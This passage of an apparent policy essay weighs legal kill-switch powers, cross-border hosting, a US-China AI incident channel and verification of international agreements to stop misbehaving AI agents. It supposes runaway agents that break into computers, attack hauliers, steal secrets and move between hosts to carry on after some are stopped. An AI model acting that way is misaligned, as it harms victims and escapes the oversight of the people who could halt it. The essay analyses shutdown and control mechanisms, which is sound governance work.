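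For a company with $10 billion of turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, equal to 15 days of the highest American daily fine. The Commission's power is aimed at models on the European market, so it may not cover an unreleased model in an internal test. The Commission would normally gather evidence and talk to the provider first, so the power suits a model with a lasting defect better than an agent that is currently breaking into computers. The power is also directed at the model's provider, so the Commission couldn't use it to make an unrelated data-centre operator switch off a rack.

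The British government has refused to create a kill-switch power, partly because blocking a model at home wouldn't stop people from using it elsewhere. That is true, but it isn't a good reason to do nothing, because a British order might be the only quick way to stop an agent running in Manchester from attacking hauliers in Rotterdam. If every country waited until its own power was enough by itself, the weakest-link problem would reappear among governments.

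China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. The Chinese government also has wide powers over its companies, so it may be able to shut down an AI system faster than a government that first has to find a suitable statute. Foreigners would find it harder to check whether it had done so.

### Should officials have the power?

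The best argument for public authority is that it covers companies that would never join a private agreement. In the earlier example where 20 hosts each bear 1 per cent of the harm, a legal penalty makes a complete stop worthwhile for them when no amount of mutual trust would. A law also treats competitors equally, so a careful host doesn't lose business to a careless one. And a host that stops an agent because an official ordered it to has a better answer to an angry customer, or to a claim that it conspired with its rivals.

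The obvious danger is that a president could switch off a model, or threaten to, because its developer had criticised him. Lieu's bill provides some protection by requiring the secretary to consult others, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the officials the secretary consults serve the same president, the bill sets no deadline for the report, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

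Officials can stop models even without such a power. In June they used export controls against Anthropic. Perez adds that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, when the government's only leverage was voluntary agreements. A statute would at least establish who decides and where to appeal. It could also make shutdowns more common, because officials with a dedicated power have less need to find an excuse for using it. A reasonable safeguard would be to have every order expire after perhaps three days unless a judge renewed it.

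Mistakes are probably more likely than abuse. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt companies' work, and that using a shutdown switch too aggressively could cause economic harm. Smaller companies are especially exposed because they are more likely to depend on one model. This risk is a strong argument for starting with a narrow order.

Courts can be too slow whether they review a shutdown order before or after it takes effect. The agent may move while officials wait for a judge's approval, but if officials can act first, a company that did nothing wrong may lose its customers before a judge hears the case. The usual compromise in other emergencies is to let officials act and then have a court review the order quickly. Lieu's bill lets the company go to court but sets no deadline for the court's decision, which could matter more than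 anything else in the bill to a company losing $50 million a day.

A kill-switch law could also give people a false sense of safety. Axios notes that no actual red button can shut off AI, because the strongest systems run across many computers. One commentator in Computer Weekly says that criminals can run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of American orders, so the AI Kill Switch Act "controls providers, not crime". He adds that detection is the main bottleneck, and that a shutdown button at every major developer would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom.

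These are good reasons not to rely on the law alone, but most of them would apply to any shutdown mechanism. Officials can authenticate their orders the way the freight company's hosts authenticate warnings. And many organisations lack even the basic ability to stop their own agents. In a Kiteworks survey cited by ITPro, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said they had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it has an interest in such findings. But if the figure is even roughly right, a duty to install and test a switch would be worth having, and it would need to cover deployers as well as the largest developers.

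### When some of the hosts are abroad

Suppose 15 of the 20 hosts in the earlier invented example are in the United States, and a new law makes all 15 obey. The other five are abroad and act voluntarily. If each foreign host has a 95 per cent chance of acting, the chance that all 20 act is 77 per cent, up from 36 per cent when no host was bound. If each foreign host has only a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all 20 act is 3 per cent. The domestic law would then achieve almost nothing, because the agent can carry on from any one host.

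A domestic order works better against an agent that can't move so easily. If each of the 20 hosts runs a separate copy that attacks different hauliers, stopping the 15 American copies prevents three-quarters of the harm, even if the five abroad keep running.

A government's power can sometimes extend beyond its borders. An American order to a large cloud company would probably affect the data centres it runs in other countries, although the local government might object. The United States also has some influence over foreign hosts through the chips they buy. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator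 may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has.

That rule covers who gets computing power, not misbehaving agents, but a future licence could require the data centre to answer warnings and stop a named system within 15 minutes. Regulators used the largest banks in a similar way to bring investment funds into the agreement on failing banks. The requirement would work only while American chips were hard to replace, and it would give other countries another reason to replace them. A government might also refuse to let the United States decide what runs in its hospitals.

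### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have taken a small step towards warning each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports. The next exchange was due by November.

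A channel between governments is useful because the victim of an AI agent often can't tell where it comes from, and an intrusion by a runaway Chinese agent could look like an attack by the Chinese state. If Chinese officials called to say that the agent was theirs and that they were stopping it, they could prevent a dangerous retaliation. But a channel doesn't oblige anyone to answer, let alone to stop a system. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

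Both governments would also worry about what they revealed. American officials might be unable to show that an agent is running in Shanghai without disclosing how they monitor networks there. Chinese officials who admitted that the agent was theirs might have to describe a secret model. Either side could also use a false warning to get the other to switch off a useful system. The two governments could begin by sharing only a few details that an honest recipient can check in its own records, such as the address an attack came from and the time it started.

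In 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed that the country whose weapon was involved would make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. This promise was fairly easy to believe, since neither side wanted one of its own missiles to start a war by accident. A promise to shut down an AI agent that is stealing a rival's secrets may be harder to believe, because the government of the country where it runs may object to it less.

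### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

Governments that won't sign an agreement on stopping AI systems today could at least draft one and keep it ready. The draft would specify the contacts, the form of a warning, the first restrictions each country would impose, and the rules for sharing evidence. If a serious incident later made governments willing to sign, officials could start from that draft.

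The Chernobyl accident shows how guidelines written in advance can help governments agree quickly after a disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, though few governments had taken much notice of them before the accident.

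Five months is very quick for a treaty, but too slow to help someone whose computers are under attack. A pre-drafted agreement mainly helps with the second incident, or with one that develops over months. Companies also can't rely on the agreement until governments sign it. Governments could get some of the benefit earlier by signing the easy parts, such as the list of contacts and the duty to reply, and leaving the duty to stop a system for later.

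Governments have one reason to negotiate the difficult parts now too. Before an incident, no government knows whether its country will be the victim or the source, so each has some interest in a rule that is fair to both. Once an incident has happened, the source will want a more lenient rule than the victim will.

### Checking a halt from outside

Most proposals for verified international halts concern the development of new models. Perez recounts, for example, that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Inspectors would verify such a halt by counting chips and looking inside large data centres, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* found no technological obstacle to either.

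Stopping a single agent is harder to verify from outside, because the data centre carries on with its other work and looks much the same. The best evidence may come from the victims, who can see whether the attack has ended. That would be enough for a first check and would require almost no resources. But the agent could be dormant or attacking somebody else, so the country where it ran would have to let an outsider examine the host's logs and the copy of the machine's memory. Governments that wouldn't admit a rival's inspectors might accept specialists from a neutral country.

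Verification matters because countries sometimes break promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. Without verification, a government could likewise claim to have shut down an AI agent while its intelligence service kept a copy.

### When a state's promise is believable

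A government that cares only about its own country has little immediate reason to stop an agent that attacks foreigners. Suppose, to use invented figures, that stopping the agent costs the country where it runs $50 million and saves the other country an average of $600 million. If the other country would respond to a refusal by refusing help later, the first country should help as long as it sees at least a one in 12 chance that it will need the same favour. If half of all refusals would go unnoticed, the chance has to be at least one in six.

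Two countries that both have many hosts and many possible victims can easily meet this condition. It is harder to meet for a small country that earns money from data centres but has few companies worth attacking, and such a country might need payment or the threat of losing its chip supply. The calculation also fails if a government thinks one incident could settle the rivalry permanently, because it would then have no future favours to protect.

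A government must also be able to keep its promises. If China asked the United States to stop an agent on an American server, officials could telephone the host, who might well agree. If the host refused, officials would have to look for an existing law that applied, as they did in June. A president can promise to use his best efforts, but until Congress gives someone the power to order a stop, China has good reason to discount any stronger promise. The same goes for a promise that the next president can withdraw. A treaty backed by domestic law would be harder to abandon, but a record of stopping small agents promptly, including some that embarrassed the government, would probably persuade other countries more than either the treaty or the law.
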